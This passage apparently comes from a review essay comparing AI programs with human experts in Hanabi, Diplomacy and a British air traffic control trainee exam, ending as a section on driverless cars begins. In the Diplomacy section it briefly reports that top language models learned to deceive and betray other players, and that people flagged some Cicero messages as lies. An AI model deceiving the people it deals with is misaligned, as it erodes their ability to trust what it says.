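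The games leave out much of what experts rely on at work, such as colleagues they know and shared procedures. Partners in the games are mostly strangers who usually can't talk to each other, and a game may last a minute.

Hanabi does have experts, however, and *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared them with two programs that drew on human games. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. The experts and the programs played with a wide range of human partners they had not practised with. All players appeared under random names, and the programs paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal which players were programs.

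Overall, both programs scored higher than the experts. The programs generally did better with non-experts, while the experts had a clear lead when their partner was another expert. Each group played few games and the margins of error were large, so this split is only a trend. It fits the other evidence that experts who share conventions do very well together but lose much of that advantage with partners who have never learned them.

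The test may also have been a little unfair to the experts. Two-player Hanabi is not especially popular among advanced players, and many play mostly with people they know so that they can discuss the game afterwards and improve their strategy together.

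## Diplomacy: learning to play with six people

Players in Overcooked and Hanabi share one score, but only one of the seven players in the board game Diplomacy can win outright, and each needs help from rivals to make much progress. The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War, with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player runs one power, such as France or Turkey, and begins with three or four units, a mix of armies and fleets. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins.

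Every turn, the players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit or help carry an army across water. There are no dice. Each unit has a strength of one and each valid support adds one, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. Players may support one another's units, and much of the bargaining is about this. In the full game they negotiate in private before writing their orders, but their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk and can signal only through their orders.

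Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. Researchers then usually give player i, who holds C_i centres, the score

C_i² / Σ_j C_j²

For example, if four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the largest scores 44% and the smallest 5%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so a player exactly as good as the other six should average one seventh, or 14.3%.

### Why self-play loses its guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can use the policy from any equilibrium. The first player's equilibrium policy earns at least some value v whatever the opponent does, and the second player's holds the first to at most v, so the result is v even if the two learned their policies from different equilibria. Sound self-play algorithms converge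 to such a policy, and in a balanced game a program that plays it will not lose on average to any opponent.

With seven players, nobody has this protection, because the other six can combine. Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. Suppose Austria and Italy would both gain by attacking Turkey. Austria could attack with Italian support, or Italy could attack with Austrian support. Either plan is stable once both players expect it. If each expects a different plan, they may both attack, or both support an attack that nobody has ordered, and either way Turkey is safe. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of settling on one of several equilibria.

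Diplomacy poses the same problem as the ring-shaped kitchen, but with six other players and far more ways to fail to coordinate. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn.

### DORA, trained without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA purely by self-play. One neural network estimates how good a position is for each player, and another proposes plausible orders. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

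1. It samples candidate sets of orders for every player.
2. It looks for better candidates by changing the orders of units close to one another on the map.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, using the estimated values of the positions they lead to.
4. It chooses its orders from that equilibrium and adjusts both networks to match the result.

The second step exists because good orders can be extremely rare. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders dislodge a dangerous French army, and choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million attempts.

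The researchers first tried DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. They invited several of its top players and let them practise against the program as much as they liked. DORA scored 87% over 26 official games and won all 13 of its games as Austria. After a statistical correction to reduce the effect of chance, the figure was 78%. The huge number of possible orders was therefore not what held self-play back. (DORA only approximates an equilibrium, however, and a program trained solely to exploit it scored about 90% against it.)

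In the seven-player game, the researchers tested each program against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. The programs in the table differ mainly in whether they learned from human games, self-play or both.

| One program against six SearchBots | Human games | Self-play | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet, retrained with a newer type of network | Yes | No | 2.1% |
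| DORA | No | Yes | 11.0% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | Yes | Yes | 36.3% |
| *Equal share* | | | *14.3%* |

Imitation alone did very poorly, and DORA, which learned by self-play alone, scored less than an equal share. The program that started from human games and then improved its value estimates by self-play scored more than three times as much as DORA.

DORA played well when the researchers reversed the seating and gave it six of the seven places. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, and even HumanDNVI-NPU scored only 3.2%. The researchers also trained DORA a second time from different random starting values. One copy of either version, playing against six of the other, scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which version was alone. Each version played well only when the other players followed its conventions. Self-play had already produced superhuman play in six-player poker, so the number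 of players cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike poker players, who have little reason to cooperate, Diplomacy players can hardly avoid it.

### A price on leaving human habit

DORA's problem was that it had learned an equilibrium that didn't suit the players it faced. One remedy is to have a program seek value but penalize it for departing from what people usually do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for Diplomacy.

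Let τ(a) be the probability that an imitation of human players gives to action a, and Q(a) the action's estimated value. The program looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a)·Q(a) − λ · Σ_a π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected value. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the program plays exactly like the imitation and grows as the two diverge. The number λ sets the weight on human habit. At the maximum, Q(a) − λ·log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, because otherwise the program could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Rearranging gives the anchoring rule:

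π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, but the second is worth more, 2 points against 1. The rule then gives:

| Weight on habit | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Human habit alone | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| λ = 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| λ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Only the difference in value matters. The one-point difference multiplies the odds of the second action by e^(1/λ), which is about 1.1, 2.7 and 148 in the three cases. An action that people never take has τ = 0, so its probability stays at zero however high its estimated value.

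In a game, Q is not fixed, because the value of supporting Italy depends on what Italy is about to order. The program therefore applies the rule to all seven players, re-estimates each player's values given the others' new policies, and repeats. The calculation starts from human habits and penalizes every departure from them, so it tends to settle on an equilibrium close to the one people play.

In no-press Diplomacy, the resulting program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played much better. Jacob and colleagues found something similar in chess, where an imitation model of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and 54.3% once the researchers added a search that looked ahead while staying close to the model. The small gain makes sense because people also calculate, and a model of their habits alone misses that.

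### Diplodocus against 62 people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the anchoring rule into self-play, so that the value estimates also came from games between fairly human-like players. They called the resulting agent Diplodocus.

Diplodocus predicts the other players' orders with a mixture of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, as if some players were calculating and others kept to habit. It chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a larger λ keeps its openings varied and human-like. If one set of orders is worth a tenth of a percentage point more of the final score than another, the difference multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 22,000 at λ = 0.0001 but by only 1.01 at λ = 0.1. So the program predicts that many people will follow habit when the choice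 is close, but it chooses the slightly better orders itself.

The researchers tested four programs with people, in 50 games each. Every game had one program and six humans, all anonymous. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that one player was a program, but not which. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. The ranks below come from Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength and the power played. They cover the 43 participants, human or machine, with at least five games.

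| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training penalized the more calculating players for departing from human-like play. BRBot had no such penalty on its own play and trained against a fixed model that imitated human players.

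DORA's result is the clearest example of a human advantage in this game. Of the 39 people who played at least five games, 28 ranked above DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player version. But the margin was modest. DORA's average score was close to an equal share, so it did about as well as a typical player in its games.

A year after DORA, nearly all human players had lost their advantage. Diplodocus-High ranked above all 39 regular human players, and Diplodocus-Low above all but one. Two people had higher averages than either version, but one had played two games and the other one. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error, each one standard error, are too wide to establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot. In a separate test among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus were more clearly ahead of BRBot, scoring 28% and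 29% against its 18%. In the tournament with humans, the contractor running it mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which program had played. They disliked DORA for reasons that fit the theory. It attacked too many neighbours at once and repeatedly played as if people would not retaliate when they plainly would. One expert noted that it failed to allow for "vindictiveness over always playing best". BRBot had the opposite fault of offering support to everybody, which made its offers useless as signals.

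One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak, though they had seen different games. All three experts still chose one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with.

### Cicero joins the conversation

In Diplomacy without talk, a player needs to know only how people move, but the full game adds promises, threats and small talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in English. The researchers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, including 40,408 with dialogue and nearly 13 million messages.

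Cicero joins a language model to a planner that uses the anchoring rule. Each time it sends or receives a message, it works through roughly these steps:

1. An imitation model predicts what each player would normally do, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions towards what would benefit each player.
3. Cicero picks the orders that do best against the predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fit what it has said.
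4. From the orders its partner might plausibly give, it picks those that would help Cicero most.
5. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders, and filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

Messages therefore change the anchor τ, and the planner determines how much weight to give them. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce after getting stuck in a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that France empties two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because emptying the provinces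 would leave it too exposed.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, and theirs was 12.4%. Comparing those two averages slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because every point it gained came out of the other six players' scores. An average player would score an equal share, 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. It finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five, behind one human player.

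These games allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's occasional blunders in conversation. They also acknowledge that Cicero modeled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders. It did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the whole game, which good human players think about constantly.

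### Did it win by talking?

A program that negotiates may win for other reasons. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to assess Cicero's negotiation separately from its victories. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and filled the remaining seats with copies of Cicero. This time the players knew that programs were taking part.

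Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it and the human players had been equally good. Its lead was larger with powers that need less coordination between armies and fleets. With Austria, which has little coastline, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. With Italy, which needs careful coordination, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Some of these averages come from only a handful of games.

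To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended orders before each round of talks, and recorded Cicero's plans in the same way. They counted persuasion as successful when a player followed a suggestion that had not been part of that player's original plan. A program extracted the suggestions from the messages with reasonable accuracy.

| Who made the suggestion | To whom | Success rate |
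|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People were thus about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's mind, and they mostly lost anyway.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three could send messages and four could not. Messaging made little difference to Cicero's results, at least among its own copies. The most useful kind added 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, being assigned France rather than Russia, the median power, added 2.8.

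The persuasion figures may understate how persuasive Cicero can be, because players became good at spotting the program and may have ignored its suggestions for that reason. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Yet an automatic check found that Cicero broke fewer commitments to people than people broke to one another, though about half of the breaches it flagged were false alarms. People said they lied in roughly 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to one another. Cicero might have persuaded people more often in the 2022 league, where nobody knew a program was playing.

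Tactics still look like the better explanation. Diplodocus had averaged 26% to 27% against people without being able to talk, slightly more than the 25.8% Cicero averaged with conversation. The comparison is loose because the players and formats were different, but it doesn't suggest that conversation added much.

### Language models since 2025

Cicero needed a specialised planner and a large archive of human games. Since 2025, researchers have mostly asked whether general-purpose language models can play without either. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any such model play the full game, including negotiation. Larger models did best, and smaller ones played adequately without any special training. The 2025 version covers 16 models, some of which played France in 20 games each against a fixed set of opponents. France is the easiest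 power to play, so these results probably overstate how well the models play.

Language models appear to develop their own style of play. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful models had learned to deceive and betray the others. Cicero, by contrast, had done well among people by being largely honest with whomever it was talking to. How much lying works best presumably depends on the other players. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists habits that may grow as models train by reinforcement learning, such as explicit exchanges of favours and non-aggression pacts in formal treaty language. These are hypotheses drawn from training records, but if they are right, the models are forming bargaining conventions that human players may not share.

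Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how people and language models negotiate. They first labelled the messages in recorded human games. Players who discussed concrete moves tended to gain more supply centres that year (a correlation of 0.24), as did those who built rapport (0.20). Models using such features correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The talk may not have caused the gains, since a player whose plans are going well has more to discuss. Language models placed in the same situations used a different mix of tactics from people, and training them on human messages brought the mix closer. That does not by itself show that they won more.

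*DipLLM* (2025) reports an average score of 23.0% for a language model trained specifically for Diplomacy, in games where players could not communicate. One copy of the model played against six copies of earlier programs, including Cicero with its planning step switched off.

The language models in these studies played against other programs, not human experts. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China. DORA showed that a program's success among similar programs reveals little about its success among people. The strongest models of late 2026 might well out-negotiate expert players, but these results don't show whether they would.

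### What the archive of human games supplied

People had an advantage over DORA because they knew what other people expect: which alliances are usual, which orders count as a friendly signal, and who will take revenge. DORA could not discover this from the rules, because the rules allow many other ways to play. Using more computing power to train it would only have made it better at its own way of playing.

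This knowledge was also available in an archive of recorded games. Once researchers trained programs on those games, software overtook most of the people who had been better than DORA. That supports the explanation that people had the advantage simply because they had more information, over the one based on situated cognition. The programs could learn the conventions without living among players, but they needed over a hundred thousand recorded games, which few fields outside online gaming can offer.

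One of the experts' complaints does fit Suchman's account. When a neighbour declined an alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing it instead of looking for another, and sometimes it sought an alliance with the player who was attacking it. A person would usually notice the misunderstanding and try something else. Diplodocus-High finished first even though it was poor at this kind of repair.

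## Air traffic control: software takes the trainee controllers' exam

Diplodocus could misjudge a neighbour in one game and still finish first, because a ranking averages over many games. The standard for air traffic controllers leaves much less room to offset a mistake with good work elsewhere. In 2025, two programs took a version of the exam that trainee controllers sit in Britain. The examiners failed both on safety, even though the programs had kept all aircraft the required distance apart.

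### Pilots, planners and the sector next door

En-route controllers look after aircraft that are climbing, cruising or descending between airports, each within a block of airspace called a sector. The London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors, which staff combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). One tactical controller normally runs each combined sector, often with support from a planning controller.

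The tactical controller gives pilots instructions called clearances, such as to climb to 32,000 feet or turn left 30 degrees. Pilots have to obey, but they take a little time to do so, and how fast an aircraft climbs depends on its weight, the weather and the airline's procedures. The planning controller helps arrange where and at what level each aircraft will enter the next sector, an agreement that controllers call a coordination. An aircraft that arrives at the wrong level disrupts the next controller's plans, so this is a multi-agent task, though everybody wants the same outcome.

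The trainees' course requires aircraft to be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both limits at once.

Experienced controllers also adjust to one another. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms. When controllers worked with an experienced colleague whose style they knew, they relied more on unspoken agreements and shortcuts, which moved aircraft through faster and saved fuel. They were more formal with newly qualified colleagues and stated their intentions explicitly. They also watched how busy their colleagues were before asking them for anything.

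This is the kind of teamwork Hutchins described on the ship's bridge, and again nobody compared it with a program's performance. Existing software predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts but does not suggest how to resolve them. Controllers learn in training never to rely on it alone.

### Setting the exam for software

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers built a simulated airspace in which programs can control traffic, and recreated NATS's basic training course inside it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers turned the course into a test for software.

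New trainees spend five months on the course. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway, then take exam exercises they have not seen. The programs' developers could use the practice exercises as often as they liked, but not the exam exercises. The exam then went as follows:

1. Each program controlled the traffic in three exam exercises of 30 minutes each.
2. An instructor from the training college watched each run and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, with written reasons.
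3. A separate, certified assessor read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory.
4. To pass, a program needed a satisfactory grade in all four.

"Controlling" means giving effective, well-timed clearances, and "planning" means seeing conflicts early and preparing for them. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor can forgive a small isolated error but will usually give a failing grade for a repeated one, and a single apparent safety error can severely lower the safety grade.

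The software had an easier job than the students in several ways. It sent its clearances as text commands, so the instructors didn't grade radio communication. They also didn't grade what the college calls human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. The researchers fixed the coordinations in advance, and the programs didn't negotiate with neighbouring controllers or ask them for help with a conflict. The exam therefore left out much of what makes the job a multi-agent task, and mainly tested whether a program could manage aircraft whose exact behaviour it could not know.

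The grades depend on instructors' opinions, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. They replayed 19 scenarios, each about half an hour long, some controlled by human trainees and some by programs, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. The mean Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two instructors rank the same runs, was 0.59 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole panel, was 0.64.

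These two results are nearly equivalent, because a mean correlation of 0.59 among seven graders implies a W of about 0.65. The agreement was far better than chance, but one instructor's grade for one run is still quite noisy, which is a reason to have three runs and a separate assessor. The instructors were as consistent about the programs as about the trainees. They could still all have been prejudiced against the way programs work, because a shared prejudice doesn't reduce agreement.

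Carvell and colleagues also checked their simulator against the college's by replaying trainees' recorded clearances in it. In the three exam exercises, aircraft ended up on average within about 0.3 nautical miles and 40 feet of where the college's simulator had put them.

### Falcon and Hawk

The two programs make decisions differently. Falcon is a value-driven algorithm that computes its values instead of learning them. It represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and levels, tries many variations, and keeps adjusting the ones that work best. It looks for the most efficient routes that meet the safety requirements and take each aircraft out of the sector as agreed.

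Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote from long interviews with controllers, instructors' comments on practice exercises, and training materials. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

Both programs took the exam in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August. In the table, "pass" means that the assessor judged the skill satisfactory, and "fail" that the assessor did not:

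| Skill | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed requirement of every solution. It did less well at controlling, where instructors look for orderly, repeatable methods but Falcon tended to produce highly optimised routes. Even in January, instructors gave Hawk higher marks than Falcon for controlling, presumably because Hawk's rules came from people who controlled the way the instructors taught.

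In Hawk's first attempt at coordination, three aircraft in two of the exercises missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried the obvious remedy of having the aircraft circle while it lost height. The assessor also wrote that Hawk seemed to know about conflicts but made short-term plans that didn't always consider the bigger picture.

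The developers then changed Hawk's rules so that it identified conflicts sooner and moved aircraft into position early. In August every aircraft reached its agreed level, and the assessor praised the early positioning. Diplomacy programs had needed over a hundred thousand recorded games to learn what human players knew, whereas Hawk's developers used interviews and a few pages of criticism. Seven months later Hawk had three more satisfactory grades. This was possible because controllers can put so much of their method into words and developers can edit a rule directly.

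Some caution about the improvement is reasonable because each attempt covered only 90 minutes of traffic. The published account also suggests that both rounds used the same three exercises. If so, the developers had already read detailed comments on Hawk's mistakes in them, so the second round was not a completely unseen test.

### Far enough apart and still unsafe

Neither program's safety report includes a loss of separation, so the safety grades need explaining. The assessor wrote that Falcon had "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk's report lists one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

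To ensure separation, a controller must give clearances that would keep the aircraft apart even if nobody gave another instruction, and even if the wind, the climb rates or the pilots' reactions turned out differently from the forecast. Let ω stand for all the things the controller can't know, and ω* for what they turned out to be on the day. Then:

- **Measured separation:** the aircraft stay far enough apart under ω*.
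- **Ensured separation:** the aircraft stay far enough apart under every plausible ω, with no further instructions.

The second condition includes the first and is much harder to meet, as an invented example with two aircraft shows. Aircraft A is flying level at 30,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 34,000 feet on a crossing track and has to leave the sector at 26,000 feet. The two will come within 5 nautical miles in 3.5 minutes. By then B must be at least 1,000 feet below A, so it has to descend at least 5,000 feet. A controller clears B to descend straight to 26,000 feet, expecting a rate of 2,000 feet per minute.

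If B descends at r feet per minute after a delay of d minutes, it loses r × (3.5 − d) feet in the time available. Pepper and colleagues compared their simulator's predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, and the predicted rate was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, in one direction or the other. Using that as the error and half a minute as the pilot's delay gives:

| What happens | Height B loses | B's distance below A |
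|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as predicted | 7,000 feet | 3,000 feet |
| The pilot starts 30 seconds late | 6,000 feet | 2,000 feet |
| B descends 566 feet per minute more slowly | 5,019 feet | 1,019 feet |
| Both | 4,302 feet | 302 feet |

On most days the result is close to the first row. The aircraft pass 3,000 feet apart, three times the minimum, and a computer that records distances flags no problem. But two ordinary deviations together would put B 302 feet below A. The industry's standard prediction model did worse in the same comparison, with an average error of 1,009 feet per minute. Even without any delay, a shortfall of that size would leave B about 530 feet above A.

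A controller who wants to ensure separation clears B only to 31,000 feet until the two aircraft have passed each other. B then levels off 1,000 feet above A, however slowly it descends and even if its radio fails, but its descent is less efficient. Turning one aircraft so that the tracks stay more than 5 nautical miles apart would also work, given enough margin for wind.

An exam that only counted losses of separation would rarely catch the first clearance. Suppose each of Hawk's six failures had a 5% chance of leading to a loss. Hawk would still have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of a clean record. But British controllers handle as many as 8,000 aircraft a day, as Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America*. If one flight in a hundred received a clearance with that 5% risk, there would be an average of four losses of separation a day at that level of traffic.

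The safety grades are not evidence of situated cognition. Suchman stressed repair along the way, whereas ensuring separation means planning as if nobody can fix problems later. Controllers do monitor and correct, but the examiners faulted the programs for relying on later corrections or good luck. The rule for ensuring separation is also explicit enough to write down, teach and, in principle, compute. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes one ingredient, a "cone of uncertainty" around each aircraft's predicted height, which Bluebird's simulator can already produce.

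### How much a failed exam proves

People wrote Hawk's rules, and Falcon calculates its routes from scratch, so neither was a learned policy. Their failure therefore doesn't show that a policy trained on good data would fail too.

The exam also compared the programs with a professional standard, not directly with controllers. Carvell and colleagues say that real students are expected to get nearly full marks in each exercise, but they do not compare the programs' grades with those of a group of students. The results therefore show only that the programs fell short of what the college requires after five months of training. Qualified controllers should be well above that level, but none took this exam. Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a pass. It was only one grade short, but that grade was for the most important skill.

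A lack of computing speed partly explains one agent's failure. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body, NATS's Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon blames limited processing power rather than the agent's method. He doesn't name the agent. Falcon seems more likely, because optimising many routes takes much more computing than following rules, but Falcon passed coordination, which is hard to square with poor teamwork. Faster code could remove the planning limit without adding to the agent's knowledge of air traffic.

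A harder objection is that the instructors may have marked down good solutions because they looked strange. Optimised routes often look strange to controllers. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers expect standard flows, tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres, and that these preferences are very difficult to express as a quantity for software to minimise. An optimiser can satisfy every mathematical constraint and still produce a route that seems erratic.

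This objection has some force for the controlling grade. But a familiar method is useful in itself when other people have to work with the result. Pilots need instructions in standard radio language that they can follow, and a colleague may have to take over in the middle of a manoeuvre. Similarly, a clever hint in Hanabi is useless to a partner who doesn't know the code.

The objection is weaker for safety, and researchers could test it by rerunning each clearance that the instructors called unsafe thousands of times, with different winds, descent rates and pilot delays, and counting the losses of separation. Bluebird's simulator runs up to 200 times faster than real time in simple scenarios, so this would take little time. If some of these clearances never led to a loss, the instructors were judging style. Carvell and colleagues don't report such a test.

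A later study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon work, and they made opposing complaints. The display marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to its next decision. It also showed Falcon's complete plans, but had none to show for Hawk because Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance.

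In one case the controllers thought Hawk was too cautious. It treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because the one behind was catching up, but only at 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that speed it takes 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. In another case they could not understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's plans were informative but hard to take in because they involved every other flight.

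The controllers often judged both programs to be below the standard of good controlling, and their trust fell further when they saw the same mistake again. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust a program that departs from their professional standards, even if its behaviour is safe and easy to follow. The findings are preliminary and consist of comments, with no scores, but they suggest that expertise in this job includes knowing when caution is unnecessary. An exam focused on unsafe clearances could fail to test that.

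### Learned policies and live traffic

Project Bluebird has also trained policies by reinforcement learning, but on much simpler problems than the exam. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), a policy had to steer two aircraft at the same level through a made-up sector while keeping them at least 5 nautical miles apart. Vertical control was a separate task with a single aircraft.

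The researchers were trying to stop such policies from constantly giving tiny corrections, which would swamp pilots and the radio. In a version of the task without collision avoidance, a policy with no penalty for giving instructions gave an average of 113 in half an hour. A penalty cut that to 14.5. Merging consecutive small turns into one larger turn, so that seven turns of 10 degrees became one of 70, cut it to 7.2.

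Collision avoidance was harder. The policy that merged small turns had 1 loss of separation in 100 half-hour test episodes, and a policy that could choose large turns directly, from 37 possible actions, had 9. Even the lower rate is far too high for real traffic, especially with only two aircraft to manage. The better policy also gave an average of 81 instructions per episode for its two aircraft, although the researchers' target was fewer than 30 per aircraft.

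The rewards in this work show how a policy could learn the difference between measured and ensured separation. The researchers criticise an earlier system whose reward penalised only actual losses of separation, because it left the policy free to make decisions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe. Their own safety reward looks ahead. If D is the present distance between the two aircraft in nautical miles and m is the smallest distance forecast on their current paths, then for D below 150 the reward is

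−(1 − D/150) · exp(−(m/5)²)

When the aircraft are 75 nautical miles apart, the penalty is 0.009 if their forecast minimum separation is 10 nautical miles, 0.18 if it is 5, and 0.5 if they are forecast to collide. The policy is therefore penalised for a dangerous course long before the aircraft come close. But the reward uses only one forecast for each situation, and ensuring separation requires allowing for many possible forecasts.

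Mallard, another Bluebird program, checks its plans against many possible futures. Kent and colleagues designed it for a future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed lanes, so it only has to choose lanes, levels and speeds. Before it issues a clearance, it simulates the traffic up to an hour ahead with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, and it rejects any plan that fails in one of these cases. If a solution creates a new conflict with a third aircraft, it goes back and tries another. This procedure in effect implements the examiners' definition of safety. So far Mallard has only resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios and gone through preliminary reviews with controllers. It had not taken the exam when Carvell and colleagues published their results.

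Trials outside the project are not much like this exam. Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, the closest system to automating controllers' decisions. It also runs on hand-written rules, and it was not yet in operation when they wrote. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that the US Federal Aviation Administration is introducing an AI-powered tool at airports around Washington. This is a rollout, not an experiment comparing software with controllers.

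The best comparison would be a "shadow" trial that Project Bluebird planned for 2026. As Karp and Iannotta describe it, a program would receive the same live information as the controllers on duty and direct simulated copies of their aircraft, without affecting the real ones. The researchers would then compare its performance with the controllers'. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, a program handled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the layer above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but the published description includes no scores.

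According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), the live trial was still an aim in January 2026, and the one-way data feed it needs was still in development. A NATS update that March reports two awards but no trial results, and none appear to be public as of early December.

Project Bluebird has made it easier for others to attempt the comparison by releasing *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the simulator that includes environments for training policies by reinforcement learning. NATS says in *NATS unveils digital-twin platform for air traffic controller recruitment* (2026) that it used a platform based on the project's research to assess would-be trainees in autumn 2025, a few months after Hawk's second attempt.

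## Driverless cars: road closures, police and remote helpers

Unlike the programs that took the controllers' exam, which had never handled a real aircraft, driverless cars already share the road with ordinary drivers, so researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove in five US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

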